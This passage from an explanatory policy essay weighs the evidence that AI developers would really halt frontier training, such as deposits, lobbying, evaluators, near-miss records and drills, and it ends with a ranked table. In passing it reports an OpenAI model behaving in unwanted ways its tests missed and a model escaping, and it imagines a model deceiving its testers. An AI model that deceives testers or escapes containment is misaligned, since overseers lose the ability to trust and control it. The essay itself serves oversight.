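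2. The deposit has to be large enough. If skipping a six-month halt is worth $10 billion to a company, and the evaluator would catch only half of all breaches, the deposit must exceed $20 billion. That is about three times OpenAI's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. A sum that deters a company today may also seem trivial once its models are more valuable, so the deposit would have to grow.
3. The depositor might take the money back by force. A state with powerful AI might be able to do this, but a company would have to go to court, so the problem is much smaller for companies.

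The condition for losing the money matters as much as the amount. A company could deposit $20 billion at little risk if it wrote the condition so narrowly that no model would ever meet it. A huge deposit is also hard to reconcile with directors' duties to shareholders, who might sue. A smaller deposit would still provide some evidence, since a company that planned to break its promise would rather not lose even $1 billion.

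### Support for laws that would bind the company

The expected cost of endorsing a bill depends on how much the endorsement raises the bill's chance of passing. Suppose a developer that does not want to pause would lose $10 billion under a law that could halt training. If its support raises the bill's chance of passing from 5% to 6%, the expected cost is $100 million, which may be a fair price for the good publicity. If its support raises the chance from 40% to 60%, the expected cost is $2 billion. What companies do when a vote is close is therefore the strongest evidence.

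Anyone can compare a company's public position with the text of a bill, and lobbying records show some of what the company doesn't say publicly. Private drafts, like the one Anthropic circulated, are harder to find. Anthropic now supports a power to block training, but no legislature has voted on one yet, so Anthropic has given up little by supporting it.

Supporting a law is also better evidence that a company would accept a joint halt than that it would stop alone. But that support may help bring about a joint halt. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) argues that signals from companies can help regulators judge each one and can also start a positive feedback loop among companies that could not sustain better practices alone.

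Executives can also commit themselves through repetition. Under the forum post's proposal, they would say in most of their interviews, and in nearly all of their testimony, that every company must pause frontier development if nobody can reliably control systems close to superintelligence. They would add that they plan to ask the government for a global pause if that happens. Each statement would be easy to make, but an executive who had made it a hundred times would be embarrassed to abandon it. No leader of a frontier developer talks this way regularly.

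### Near-misses and rejected pauses

In July, OpenAI reported that an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods had behaved in unwanted ways that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from what it had seen, strengthened the safeguards and restored access. It has acknowledged dozens of further incidents since the Hugging Face attack. These disclosures count in OpenAI's favour because they invite lawsuits and bad publicity, but they count for less where an outsider might have found the incident anyway.

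A company would tell outsiders more if it published the pauses its managers considered and rejected, with their reasons. Outsiders could then see which dangers were enough to make it stop and which were not. Suppose a developer halted after a model escaped, but carried on after a different model deceived its testers in 3% of trials. Outsiders would learn that the developer treats poor containment as a reason to stop but tolerates some deception, and they could make a much better guess about the next case.

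No developer publishes a list like this. Anthropic's risk reports come closest, because in them the company explains why it went ahead. An unwilling company could leave out the most embarrassing cases, so an evaluator would need to compare the list with internal records. Companies may also disclose less as the stakes rise. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) expects that what AI labs voluntarily share with the US government will prove insufficient as transparency becomes more expensive.

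### Where good evidence can mislead

OpenAI's halts in 2026 are the most obvious evidence that a company would be willing to stop, but OpenAI faced fairly mild commercial pressure to continue at the time. Suppose that after an attack like the one in July, 95% of willing companies and 85% of unwilling ones would stop some training for two weeks. Seeing a company do so should then raise a 20% estimate that it is willing to only about 22%, the same increase as from reading a policy.

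Short halts might make a longer one more likely by giving a company practice, depending on what its staff think the halts achieved. Engineers who found and fixed serious flaws during a halt may be more willing to stop again, but managers may resist if they think the company fell behind competitors for no benefit.

Evidence about a company's leaders, such as a chief executive's personal conviction, loses its value when those leaders leave or someone else buys the company. Public shareholders can also elect new directors, unless the founders hold enough votes to stop them. A contract usually survives a change of management.

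Companies that are unwilling to stop will imitate any sign that observers come to trust. Suppose 10% of unwilling companies used to perform a certain act, but 35% do so once it becomes popular with regulators. The act then raises a 20% estimate that a company would stop to 26% instead of 56%. Companies will find the easiest version of each item, such as appointing an evaluator without giving it access to the important records, so observers have to keep checking what each arrangement allows.

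### The evidence ranked

The list below ranks each item by how much more likely a company that would stop is to provide it than a company that wouldn't, assuming a demanding version of the item. Evidence rated "strong" is roughly as informative as the act that raised the estimate from 20% to 56%, and evidence rated "very weak" is no more informative than the policy text. The ratings are judgements, since nobody has measured them.

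| Rank | Evidence | Strength | Cost to an unwilling company | Who can check | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A large deposit lost if the company skips a halt | Strong | The deposit | Escrow holder and evaluator | No developer has done it |
| 2 | Power to halt training held by people with no equity, whom executives cannot remove | Strong | Loss of control over its most valuable work | Readers of charters and filings | No leading developer has gone this far |
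| 3 | Decisive support for a law that can halt training | Moderate to strong, mainly for a joint halt | High if the vote is close | Anyone, except for private lobbying | Anthropic has asked for one; no vote yet |
| 4 | Long-term evaluators free to publish | Moderate | Exposure if it skips a halt | The evaluators | Anthropic has begun |
| 5 | A precise test for restarting, set in advance and judged by outsiders | Moderate | A halt that may last for months | The outside judge | OpenAI set looser conditions after stopping |
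| 6 | Customer and investor contracts that allow safety delays | Moderate | Discounts for a right it never expects to use | Customers, investors and readers of filings | No developer has publicised one |
| 7 | A full record of near-misses and rejected pauses | Weak to moderate | Embarrassment and legal risk | Evaluators with internal records | Companies disclose some incidents but not rejected pauses |
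| 8 | Drills with published stopping times | Weak for willingness, strong for ability | A few idle hours | Evaluators with system logs | OpenAI has published times from a real escape |
| 9 | A short halt after an incident | Very weak | Little, if the repairs were necessary anyway | Mostly the company itself | OpenAI and Anthropic have done it |
| 10 | A policy that promises to stop | Very weak | Almost nothing until a halt is due | Any reader | Several developers have one |
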